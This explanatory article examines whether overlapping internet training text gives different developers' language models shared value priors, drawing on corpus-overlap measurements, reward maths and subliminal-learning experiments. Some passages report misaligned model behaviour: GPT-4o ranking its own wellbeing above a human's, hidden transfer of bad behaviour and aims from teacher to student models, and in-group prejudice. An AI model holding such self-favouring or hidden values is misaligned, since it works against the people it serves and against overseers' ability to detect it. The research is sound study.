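# Shared internet training text as a common origin of language model values

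## What is the claim that shared training text gives language models common values?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large collection of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta build these models separately and in competition, but they draw on many of the same collections of human writing. Some researchers suspect that this overlap gives the models similar preferences about freedom, fairness, loyalty or the worth of a life, as well as knowledge of the same facts. The idea is modeled on an older argument about why human beings resemble one another.

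### The argument from a shared genome

That argument starts from sexual reproduction, which gives every child a reshuffled half of each parent's genes. Complicated biological machinery depends on many genes working together. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calculates that if a mechanism needs six genes, and each occurs independently in a tenth of the population, about one person in a million has the full set. Natural selection can do little with a mechanism that rare. A gene that depends on another therefore spreads only once the other is nearly universal, and by the time evolution has built something with dozens of parts, everybody has some version of it. Yudkowsky applies this to the brain, and points out that joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise seem to occur in every known culture, with the same facial expressions. John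 Tooby and Leda Cosmides had already made the scholarly case in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), while granting that people differ genetically in many ways.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he overstated his case. They pointed to frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant is an advantage only while it is rare, so several types can persist in one population. One reader suspected that human personalities differ in this way. Genes also don't give people fully formed opinions. Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, discusses proposed innate learning biases and emotional mechanisms through which people quickly acquire the values of their culture. On that account, people inherit shared mechanisms for learning values but learn different values in different cultures. These mechanisms have to be inherited genetically because, as the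 AI researcher Quintin Pope observes in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Humans can pass on only some of what they learn, through culture.

None of this applies to machines. Engineers can change many components at once, as Yudkowsky himself remarked in the discussion under his essay, and need not wait for one to spread through a population before adding the next. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, pictures all the humans who ever lived as a single dot in an enormous space of possible minds, and uses "artificial intelligence" for everything outside the dot. This picture removes the guarantee that minds will be similar, but does not show that they must differ. In an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writing, Yudkowsky warns against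 claiming either that all minds do something or that no minds do. Two AI systems may well agree, but because they have no common ancestry, something else has to cause the agreement.

### From a predictor of text to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a collection of text called a corpus. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers, preferences or rewards until it behaves as an assistant like ChatGPT.

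In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked several models, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A base model has not been trained specifically to answer questions, so it might continue those words with another quiz question, a web commenter's joke or an answer. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, including "love" and "freedom". An assistant also computes probabilities, but post-training has concentrated them on text that looks like a reply.

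Christian and colleagues compared the assistant versions of two small models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and looked for the tokens on which their probabilities differed most. The token most characteristic of Llama was "Freedom". For Gemma, it was a piece of formatting, followed by "Love". They then tested the base versions with 54 variants of the question, over 82 nouns that both vocabularies contain, and found the same difference. For questions about the best thing, Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. For questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

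A model's expressed values are the pattern of preferences it shows in its answers or choices. The term does not imply a motive behind the answers. "Value prior" is a narrower term for the probabilities that a base model gives to competing value-laden answers before post-training changes them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses "prior" more loosely, for the values that any model shows without standing instructions, and applies that definition to 106 base and chat models. The narrower definition suits the question of shared text better because a chat model's default answers mix the effects of pretraining and post-training.

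### The claim and its early versions

The claim is that language models from different developers have similar value priors because they learned from much the same human writing, and that enough of this similarity lasts through post-training to show in the values the finished assistants express. On this view, the corpus is a common source of values for models, as the genome is for humans.

The clearest published statement of the claim comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and fitted numerical scores, or utilities, to each model's choices. Pairs of models that did better on a standard test of knowledge tended to have more similar utilities. The researchers infer a shared factor, "likely stemming from extensive pre-training on overlapping data". They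 rightly call this a hypothesis and support it by analogy. Large models' representations of facts tend to converge with scale, so perhaps their utilities do too. But agreement would rise with capability in much the same way if the developers of the strongest models post-trained them similarly.

Earlier versions of the claim were mostly about models resembling people rather than one another. Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) responds to the idea that the space of possible minds is vast by arguing that real AI systems will occupy only a small part of it, partly because developers train them mostly on human-written text, which makes them more like humans.

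*Nature < Nurture for AIs*, an undated essay on Scott Viteri's website, mentions GPT-4, so it dates from 2023 or later. It argues that training data and training procedure matter more than hardware and architecture for what a capable AI turns out to be. However, Viteri's main reason for expecting common values is what he calls functionality, rather than shared text. He argues that few kinds of mind work well, and that a civilisation able to build advanced AI must first have learned to cooperate on a large scale. He expects that octopuses who had invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, would by then have reasonably human values, with no human text involved. As a point against his own view, he notes that even large base models are "pretty alien".

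The argument over alien and humanlike minds has since turned to how models misbehave. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) reconstructs the reasoning of Barnett and his co-authors as saying that if models had alien drives, the bad behaviour researchers elicit from them should look alien, but it mostly looks human. The commenter also suggests a counterargument, that an alien that wanted to persuade or threaten people would do it in human language, and that some of what models do is already odd, such as their reactions to adversarial inputs. Humanlike misbehaviour is weak evidence for a common origin in text, because it concerns how much models resemble people and leaves open how much they resemble each other.

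### Four premises

The claim is true only if four things are all true, and evidence for one of them may be irrelevant to the rest or even count against another.

1. Models share much of their text.
2. Predicting text passes on values, and not only knowledge about values.
3. The values that models inherit in this way agree from model to model.
4. Those values survive later training.

The premise that language models share training text is the easiest part of the claim to measure, though two developers can start from the same web pages and then filter, repeat and mix them differently. The premise fails if the training corpora of leading models have little in common. It also fails to support the claim if the shared text has little bearing on values. For example, two models could share large amounts of computer code and product listings but get their moral vocabulary from different sources.

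It is harder to tell whether prediction passes on values. To predict human writing well, a model has to learn that misers hoard and that most parents love their children, but this does not mean that its own default answers will favor either attitude. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, notes that the training objective does not account for whether the text is true or correct, and concludes that we should not assume models are aligned with universal human values. An experiment could settle the question by training models on versions of the corpus that express different values and comparing the results. If the models differ only in how they describe other people's values, and not in their own default choices, then pretraining has taught them about values without passing any on.

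The claim could be wrong in two ways. Base models trained on heavily overlapping corpora might disagree, because web text contains nearly every opinion and small differences in the mixture could change a model's defaults. Or they might agree, but no more than models trained on unrelated text, in which case something other than shared text, perhaps Viteri's functionality, would explain the agreement.

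The split between Llama and Gemma is evidence against a strong version of this premise, since it appears in the base models. Christian and colleagues also examined ten reward models, which score answers so that developers can train another model towards high scores. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based reward models had on average five words about relationships and none about individual achievement, while Llama-based ones had 3.67 and 2.33. Words like "love" therefore outnumber words like "freedom" in both families, and the lists are fairly similar but differ in emphasis. How much this counts against the premise depends on the scale of comparison. The two families' values are not identical, but they may be nearly indistinguishable when compared with the whole range of imaginable minds.

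The claim assumes that values inherited from pretraining survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes and disputes a common opposing assumption, that pretraining yields "a relatively neutral substrate" whose values later stages then shape. If this opposing assumption is correct, assistants resemble one another because their developers reward similar conduct, and the training text contributes little to the resemblance. The premise that inherited values survive would be false if the same post-training produced the same values whatever base model it started from.

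The mathematics of reward training gives some reason to expect survival. Suppose a developer adjusts a model to earn a high reward while penalising any drift away from the base model. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the ideal solution, which Christian and colleagues set out, is

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y)).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the base model's probabilities, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for one answer $a$ by the formula for another answer $b$ removes $Z_x$:

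$$\frac{\pi_r(a|x)}{\pi_r(b|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b|x)}\,\exp\big(\beta\,[r(x,a)-r(x,b)]\big).$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the assistant keeps the base model's odds between them. For example, if the base model makes "freedom" twice as likely as "love", so does the assistant. A higher reward for "love" lowers those odds, and "love" becomes the more likely answer once its reward exceeds that of "freedom" by more than $(\ln 2)/\beta$. Real training only approximates this, and developers do reward some values over others, so the formula predicts that the base model's odds will persist mainly among values that developers reward equally. The reward itself may depend on pretraining. Christian and colleagues found the Llama and Gemma tilts in reward models that were fine-tuned in the same way on the same preference data.

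Other evidence on whether values survive post-training is less direct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-training mostly changed matters of style, such as discourse markers, and left the substance of answers unchanged. But that work studied word choice in general, and a small change in wording can turn "yes" into "no" on a moral question. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* the researchers tried to predict from post-training data how a model's values would change, and they call their results somewhat inconclusive. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses a more controlled approach. It starts with base models such as Qwen3-8B-Base, varies only the post-training across five approaches, and tests the results both on questions that the training covered and on questions that it did not.

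The Llama and Gemma result supports the premise that values survive later training, because a tilt in the base models reappears in the assistants and the reward models. It also counts against the premise that base models start with similar values, because the tilt differs between the two families. Strong inheritance could preserve either differences or similarities between models, depending on how similar their value priors were.

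### Three meanings of "shared values"

The claim that models share values may mean that the models agree with one another, ranking outcomes in a similar order. Mazeika and colleagues report this kind of convergence. The claim may instead mean that models agree with people, which is closer to what Pope had in mind. Or it may mean that different models favour compatible outcomes, which could all happen together.

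Two models can agree with each other without agreeing with most people or having compatible goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, implied that it placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If a second company's assistant gave exactly the same answers, the two would agree perfectly on a questionnaire, but presumably not with the American or most other people. "My wellbeing" would also refer to a different system in each case, so if both systems acted on their answers, they would come into conflict as soon as they needed the same scarce computers. Models with different preferences can still be compatible. If one favours more chess and another favours more poetry, both preferences can usually be satisfied.

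Even if language models share values, those values may not be good. Savcisens describes models that favour an in-group and disparage outsiders, a prejudice they probably absorbed from biased training data. The models may well share this prejudice with one another, as they do with many people.

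## How much training text do different models share?

Common Crawl is an archive of web pages that a non-profit of the same name collects and publishes for anyone to download. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, reviewed the technical papers of well-known language models and found Common Crawl listed as a source for OpenAI's GPT-3, Meta's Llama 1 and Microsoft's Phi-2. GPT-3 and Llama 1 also used Wikipedia and collections of books. From lists like these, Vu and colleagues conclude that training sets "overlap substantially". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, cite that conclusion as one possible reason why different models give such similar answers to open-ended questions.

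Neither group measured the overlap, and two developers who both start from Common Crawl may end up training on quite different pages.

### From web crawl to training set

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the whole process of turning web pages into training text. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, running to the end of 2024. Web pages are stored as HTML code, so they first used a program to separate the readable text from the menus and formatting. They then removed spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and used a language classifier to keep only English. That left 38.8 billion documents.

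Most of these documents were copies. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates, such as the same article on several sites under different headers, reduced that to 9.8 billion. A final pass over boilerplate left 9.7 billion, about 4% of the original number.

The developers next sorted the pages into 24 topics and scored each page for quality. To choose proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures and estimated which mixture would do best on tests of mathematics, code and question answering. The result was a large increase in the share of science and software pages. Within each topic they favoured the highest-scoring pages, repeating some of them up to seven times. Finally, they combined the web pages with other sources:

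| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Research papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
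| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The developers' choices changed the balance of the available text. On average, training used each token of code three times and each token of the mathematical pages more than four times, but it used little more than half as many web tokens as the pool contained. The training data for GPT-3 and Llama 1 included separate collections of books, but this mix has none apart from the textbooks in Wikibooks.

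Developers of open models also reuse one another's finished datasets. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the training data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The web pages came from DCLM-Baseline, a public corpus made from Common Crawl, and the code came from the StarCoder dataset. Most of the rest came from Dolma, an earlier Allen Institute corpus. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper from Hugging Face, reports that a web mix of 40% DCLM and 60% FineWeb-Edu, another filtered version of Common Crawl, worked well for the team's own small model. Olmo 3 takes its code and its mathematical web pages from datasets that the SmolLM2 team built.

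Developers also reuse each other's filtering rules. *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains that DCLM's rules come from an older corpus, RefinedWeb. The Olmo 3 developers then followed DCLM's procedure closely. The first premise of the claim about shared values therefore looks sound for open models, because their developers often start from the same text and clean it in similar ways.

### Measured overlap

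Direct measurements are scarcer. *Zyda* (2024) describes an attempt to merge the main open corpora of the time into one, and reports many duplicate documents across them. The most detailed counts are for languages other than English. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, pooled public web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. One of these was FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor of a 15-trillion-token corpus that *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) introduced. They broke every document into overlapping strings of five characters and estimated how similar the resulting sets were. For two documents with sets $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

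$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

and a pair counted as near-duplicates if the estimate exceeded 0.8.

Removing near-duplicates cut the pooled Arabic text by 41%, from 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion, and cut the Turkish and Hindi text by 45% and 42%. The corpora shared less text than these losses suggest. Only about 30% of the remaining Arabic text had come from two or more of the seven corpora, and less than 1% from five or more. One corpus, ArabicWeb24, kept 94% of its documents. Its contents may have been nearly all unique, but the figure is hard to interpret because the procedure keeps the first copy of a document it finds, so corpora processed earlier lose less.

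Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, show that changing only the program that extracts text from HTML can make two corpora diverge. They processed the same crawl three times with the same filters, using the extractors behind DCLM, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC, three widely used open corpora. Of the pages that survived filtering in at least one version, 61% survived in only one. This is probably because the final filter kept only about the top-scoring ninth of pages, so a stray menu or a missing table could change whether a page was kept.

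Yet models trained on the three versions did about equally well on standard tests of language understanding. Models can evidently learn much the same things from different pages of one crawl. Just as two pollsters who question separate samples of one population should get similar results, two models trained on separate samples of the web might acquire similar value priors even if they share no pages. Counting shared pages may therefore be too strict a test of the first premise, which requires only that developers drew the pages from the same population.

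Corpora can also draw on different populations of documents. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a corpus of German academic web pages and PDFs, 88% of which have no match in the German reference corpora. Filters also turn a random sample into a selective one. FineWeb-Edu selects for educational material, while DCLM includes more conversational writing, and either kind of selection might affect which values a model picks up.

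Even developers who hold identical pages can train on them in different proportions. Let $w_1(d)$ be the share of the first model's training tokens that come from document $d$, and $w_2(d)$ the same for the second model. A simple measure of the text they have in common is

$$O = \sum_d \min\big(w_1(d),\, w_2(d)\big),$$

which is 1 for identical mixtures and 0 for mixtures with no document in common. Suppose both developers have the same 100 pages, all equally long. The first uses every page once. The second drops the worst 40, uses the next 55 once, and uses the best five seven times each, a simplified version of a scheme in *Olmo 3*. The second model then sees 90 pages' worth of text, of which 35 come from only five pages. $O$ works out at 0.6, although the first model also saw every page that the second one did.

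Nobody outside the companies can calculate $O$ for two leading commercial models. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", and notes that many models with public parameters come without their training data. Vu and colleagues trace how companies came to disclose less about their data, and suspect that copyright lawsuits are the reason. Meta named the sources for Llama 1, but said only that Llama 2 used "a new mix of publicly available online data". OpenAI listed Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books as sources for GPT-3, but gave no information for GPT-4.

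When a company doesn't disclose the details of its training data, outsiders have to guess which pages its filters removed, how often it repeated the rest, and how much of the text other models wrote. Some of the text may also be unavailable to rivals. Meta, for example, says Llama 4's training data includes information from its own products and services.

### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by a model or another program. In distillation, they use a "teacher" model's output to train a "student" model to behave similarly. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information. Google trained the smaller Gemma 2 models on such probabilities. The leaning towards "love" that Christian and colleagues found in Gemma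 2 2B may therefore have come partly through a larger Google model.

Olmo 3 was trained partly on text from several other models. After pretraining, its developers added a midtraining stage, a shorter period of next-token training on selected text. Datasets that they label synthetic supply about 58% of the 100 billion tokens in this stage. Models wrote somewhat less than that, because a few of these datasets, such as Flan, consist largely of older human-made examples that researchers fitted into templates. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen models wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and reworked mathematical web pages. Other datasets contain step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini.

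These datasets amount to about 1% of the six trillion pretraining tokens. But they come late in training, when a small amount of text can have a large effect. In one trial, the developers trained a model on ten billion tokens, half of them synthetic mathematics, and its score on a test of school-level arithmetic problems rose by 38.2 points. This result doesn't show whether values shift as readily as arithmetic skill.

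Model-written text also enters training data by accident, because people post it online and crawlers collect it. Vu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI systems wrote up to 40% of the content on some popular sites, such as Quora. They ask what happens when several developers keep updating their models on a web that contains output from all of those models.

In their mathematical model, a share $\alpha$ of each update consists of text from the latest generation of all the developers' models. Of the remainder, a share $\beta$ is the developer's private data and $1-\beta$ is public data that everyone uses. The simplest case leaves out sampling noise and assumes that all the datasets cover the same range of inputs. What developer $k$'s model learns at update $t$ is then

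$$\theta_{t,k} = (1-\alpha)\big[\beta\, p_k + (1-\beta)\, c\big] + \alpha\, m_{t-1}.$$

Here $p_k$ is what the private data alone would teach, $c$ is what the public data alone would teach, and $m_{t-1}$ is the average of all the models in the previous round. Both $c$ and $m_{t-1}$ are the same for everyone, so they vanish when we subtract one model's equation from another's:

$$\theta_{t,1} - \theta_{t,2} = (1-\alpha)\,\beta\,(p_1 - p_2).$$

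If half of each update is model-written text, the difference between two models falls to half of what it would be without that text and stays there. Each model also learns something from other developers' private data, because that data shaped the models whose text it trains on.

Vu and colleagues tested the idea on three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta, giving each copy its own set of science or mathematics questions as private data. Over 15 rounds of updates, copies that trained on one another's output came to perform similarly on each task. On one task, the loss (a measure of prediction error) of a copy that had not specialised in it fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the copy that had. These are very small models, and the experiment measured skill rather than values. The researchers also assume that all the new text in an update is model-written, whereas a real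 web crawl also collects new human writing.

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an undated essay from the research organisation Forethought, considers how one generation of models influences the next. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, keep the reasoning that led to correct answers, and may add it to the training data of later models. The essay calls the resulting carry-over of behaviour "direct inertia". It also describes a second route, in which people write about how Claude or ChatGPT behaves and later models train on those descriptions.

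One can object that developers select the reasoning for being correct, so it should carry few values. This objection would be strong if correct mathematics could convey only mathematics, but the essay cites experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's aims even after researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them. Forethought conjectures that developers can overcome this inertia fairly easily for narrow, noticeable behaviours by training against them, but will find broad attitudes or goals harder to change.

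### Subliminal learning

There is now evidence that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data that seem to have nothing to do with the trait. This is called subliminal learning, and Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their method. The experimenters give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, then train the student on those answers and ask it about cats.

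*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts the original results from Cloud's group. Student models trained on number sequences from a teacher model that loved owls chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, although the group had filtered out references to the trait. Teachers trained to behave badly also passed on their bad behaviour through numbers.

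Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the fact that teacher and student had started as the same model, according to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. The core of the argument fits in a few lines. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes its parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by roughly $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

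$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different parameters, its $J$ differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds.

Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary English. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They told the teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or contained words related to the animal. They trained students on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared them with students trained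 on paraphrases from a teacher that had not received the instruction.

The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. The preferences for elephants and wolves rose by less than three points, and the change for owls was not statistically significant. The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. They acknowledge that the paraphrases may have differed subtly in meaning from the originals, since no human checked them systematically. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that a preference for tigers transferred through paraphrases in a Llama model. It traces the effect to a single "steering vector", a fixed direction in which the training shifts the model's internal activity.

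In both paraphrase experiments the teacher and student were the same model, which says little about competitors whose models start from different parameters. Cloud's group found no transfer between independently initialised models, and this made a shared start look necessary. Tang and colleagues show that it isn't. They used two families of small open base models, Pythia and OLMo, and varied the starting parameters, the order of the training text, the corpus, the size and the architecture. With number sequences as the training data, they counted the students that favoured the target animal more than any control student did:

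| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same start, different text order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different start and text order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different start and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every condition, but it was usually much weaker between different models. In the Pythia experiments, the strongest cases of transfer between different models often occurred after the student had been trained for so long that its general language ability had declined.

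When the student instead learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In the main comparison, students gained no consistent advantage from having the same base model as their teacher. This transfer is less mysterious because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, and removing the names sharply reduced it. Developers can easily distil their own models or open ones this way, but a rival's commercial service rarely provides the full probabilities.

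Nearly all of this evidence concerns favourite animals, so it tells us little about honesty or fairness. Between competing companies' models, hidden signals are probably a minor influence compared with the overt content of model-written text. A student model trained on thousands of another assistant's replies can learn directly from their content how that assistant refuses requests or discusses moral dilemmas. Gisler and colleagues expect transmission in realistic training to occur more obviously through explicit mentions, which they deliberately filtered out.

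### Is the common source still human writing?

Before post-training, Olmo 3 learns mostly from text written by people. Web pages and academic documents supply the great majority of this training text, and deliberately synthetic datasets supply about 1%. The web pages also include an unknown quantity of model-written text that Common Crawl collected after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Other developers have used much more synthetic text. Microsoft, for example, used synthetic "textbooks" to train Phi-1.5 and Phi-2. The proportion for the largest commercial models is not public.

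Synthetic text usually draws on human writing. When Qwen writes questions about a Wikipedia article, the facts come from the article's human authors. But Qwen's training affects which facts it picks and how it phrases them, and many other models are trained on the output of the same few companies' models. Chatbot text also influences which human-written pages are selected for training. The Olmo 3 developers included collections of chatbot conversations among the examples of good text they used to train the classifier that scores web pages for quality.

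This makes agreement between recent models harder to explain. If two assistants give the same answer to a moral question, they may have learned it from similar human pages, or from a third model whose output both developers used. Older base models make it easier to separate these explanations. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, dates from 2020, when the web contained almost no text written by chatbots. If Pythia and other base models trained on text from that period express similar values, they almost certainly did not learn them from one another's output.

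## How could learning to predict text pass on values?

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. No step in the process concerns the model's values, so any values that pretraining passes on are a by-product of learning to predict text.

### What the training objective rewards

In a hypothetical corpus, 60% of the writers who begin "The greatest thing ever is" continue with "love" and 40% with "freedom". The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, so the penalty is large when the model is confident in the wrong word. A model that gives "love" a probability of 0.6 and "freedom" 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a smaller penalty when the next word is "love" but a much larger one when it is "freedom", and its average is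 0.98.

In general, let $p(x|c)$ be the probability that token $x$ follows context $c$ in the text, and $q(x|c)$ the probability that the model assigns to it. The average penalty over the text is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[-\log q(x|c)\big] = \mathbb{E}_p\big[-\log p(x|c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{p(x|c)}{q(x|c)}\right].$$

The first part is the entropy of the text, its unpredictability, which no model can reduce. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the text's everywhere. In the example, the entropy is 0.67 and the overconfident model's KL divergence adds 0.31. Minimising the cross-entropy is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence, as Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models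 and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*.

The objective rewards a model for matching the proportions of opinion in the text, so when writers disagree, a good predictor gives divided answers rather than always taking the majority's side. Any two models that fitted the same text distribution perfectly would make identical predictions, whoever built them. Shared text would therefore guarantee shared value priors if learning were perfect.

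Real models fall well short of this, partly because they are too small. Another reason is that almost every passage longer than a few words occurs only once in a corpus, so it has one continuation and there are no proportions of different continuations to match. The model has to estimate the probabilities from similar passages, and the training objective doesn't specify which passages count as similar.

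### Same recipe, different models

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how far apart models end up if they learn from the same text in the same way. The study compared copies of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the number from which a training program derives its random choices, such as the starting parameters. There were five copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points in training, the researchers calculated the KL divergence between the copies' predictions on a sample of 4,662 tokens from the Pile.

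The copies did not simply become more and more alike:

| Training step | What the models are learning | Similarity between copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little: all tokens are about equally probable | Stays level |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is, regardless of context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the context | Falls sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to make better use of longer contexts | Rises slowly in larger models |

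Between steps 256 and 2,000, the copies' predictions diverged even though each copy was getting better at predicting the text. For example, suppose the right probability for some word is 0.6 and two copies both start at 0.5. If one moves to 0.55 and the other to 0.65, each has halved its error, but their predictions now differ by 0.1.

Copies of larger models returned to agreement faster, and copies of the smallest never did. At the end of training, the copies agreed best on common tokens and on function words, such as pronouns and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, adjectives and verbs, and they disagreed more on rare tokens than they had before training. This slightly weakens the case for common values, because writers express values mostly in nouns, adjectives and verbs. The copies also agreed well on modal verbs such as "should", but a moral judgment usually depends on the verb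 that follows.

These results may not extend very far because the models are tiny by current standards, the text is English, and the models weren't tested on moral questions. The trend with size suggests that large models would agree more closely. Even so, anyone who compares the values of two companies' models should allow for the differences that would appear if one company ran the same training procedure twice.

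### A mixture of authors

A corpus has many authors, and a passage often leaves open which kind of author wrote it. Kang and colleagues treat the next stretch of text as a mixture over the possible states of its author, such as their beliefs, emotions and goals. For a context $c$, an answer $y$ and an author $z$,

$$p(y|c) = \sum_z p(z|c)\, p(y|c,z).$$

The probability of an answer is the average of the probabilities that each possible author would give it, weighted by how likely each author is given the context. If a question about eating meat appears on a vegan forum, most of the weight goes to vegans. If it appears without any context, the weight is spread over everyone who might write such a question and answer.

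The formula can be used to calculate how partly overlapping corpora affect models' answers. Suppose developers A and B have corpora with 80% of their text in common. Writers endorse some view with probability 0.7 in the shared text, 0.9 in the rest of A's corpus, and 0.1 in the rest of B's. If the question comes up equally often in the shared and separate text, and both models learn perfectly, A's model endorses the view with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.74$ and B's with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. Both models therefore endorse the view more often than not.

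Topics are rarely spread so evenly, though. If the context is $k$ times as common in the unshared text as in the shared text, the unshared text supplies a fraction

$$w = \frac{0.2k}{0.8 + 0.2k}$$

of all the relevant passages, and the gap between the two models is $0.8w$.

| How common the context is in the unshared text | Unshared fraction of relevant passages | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
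| A tenth as common | 2% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Equally common | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Ten times as common | 71% | 0.84 | 0.27 |

In the last row, the models give opposite answers most of the time, although four-fifths of their text is the same. A large overlap therefore doesn't guarantee agreement on a given question. Posts from Meta's own services might cause such disagreement on topics that people discuss mainly on social media. But if nearly every writer in every source takes the same view, the models will agree on it even if they share no text.

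The example leaves out generalisation. A real model trained on few passages about one topic also uses what it learned from related topics, which could pull A and B back towards the shared text. Training also puts little pressure on a real model to get a rare question right. If the context in the last row turns up once in a million tokens, a model that answers 0.5 instead of 0.84 adds only about a quarter of a millionth to its average penalty. Its answer may depend as much on chance in training as on what the corpus contains, which fits the divergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found on rare tokens.

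Base models behave roughly as the mixture formula suggests. Kang and colleagues took conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and people's chats with AI systems, and had seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions continue them in the role of the human. The base models gave real human replies about the same probability as their own, as they should if both come from one distribution. The instruction-tuned versions gave their own replies very high probabilities and human replies much lower ones. The fit isn't perfect, because base models occasionally went off topic and could lose track of the speaker's intentions over long contexts.

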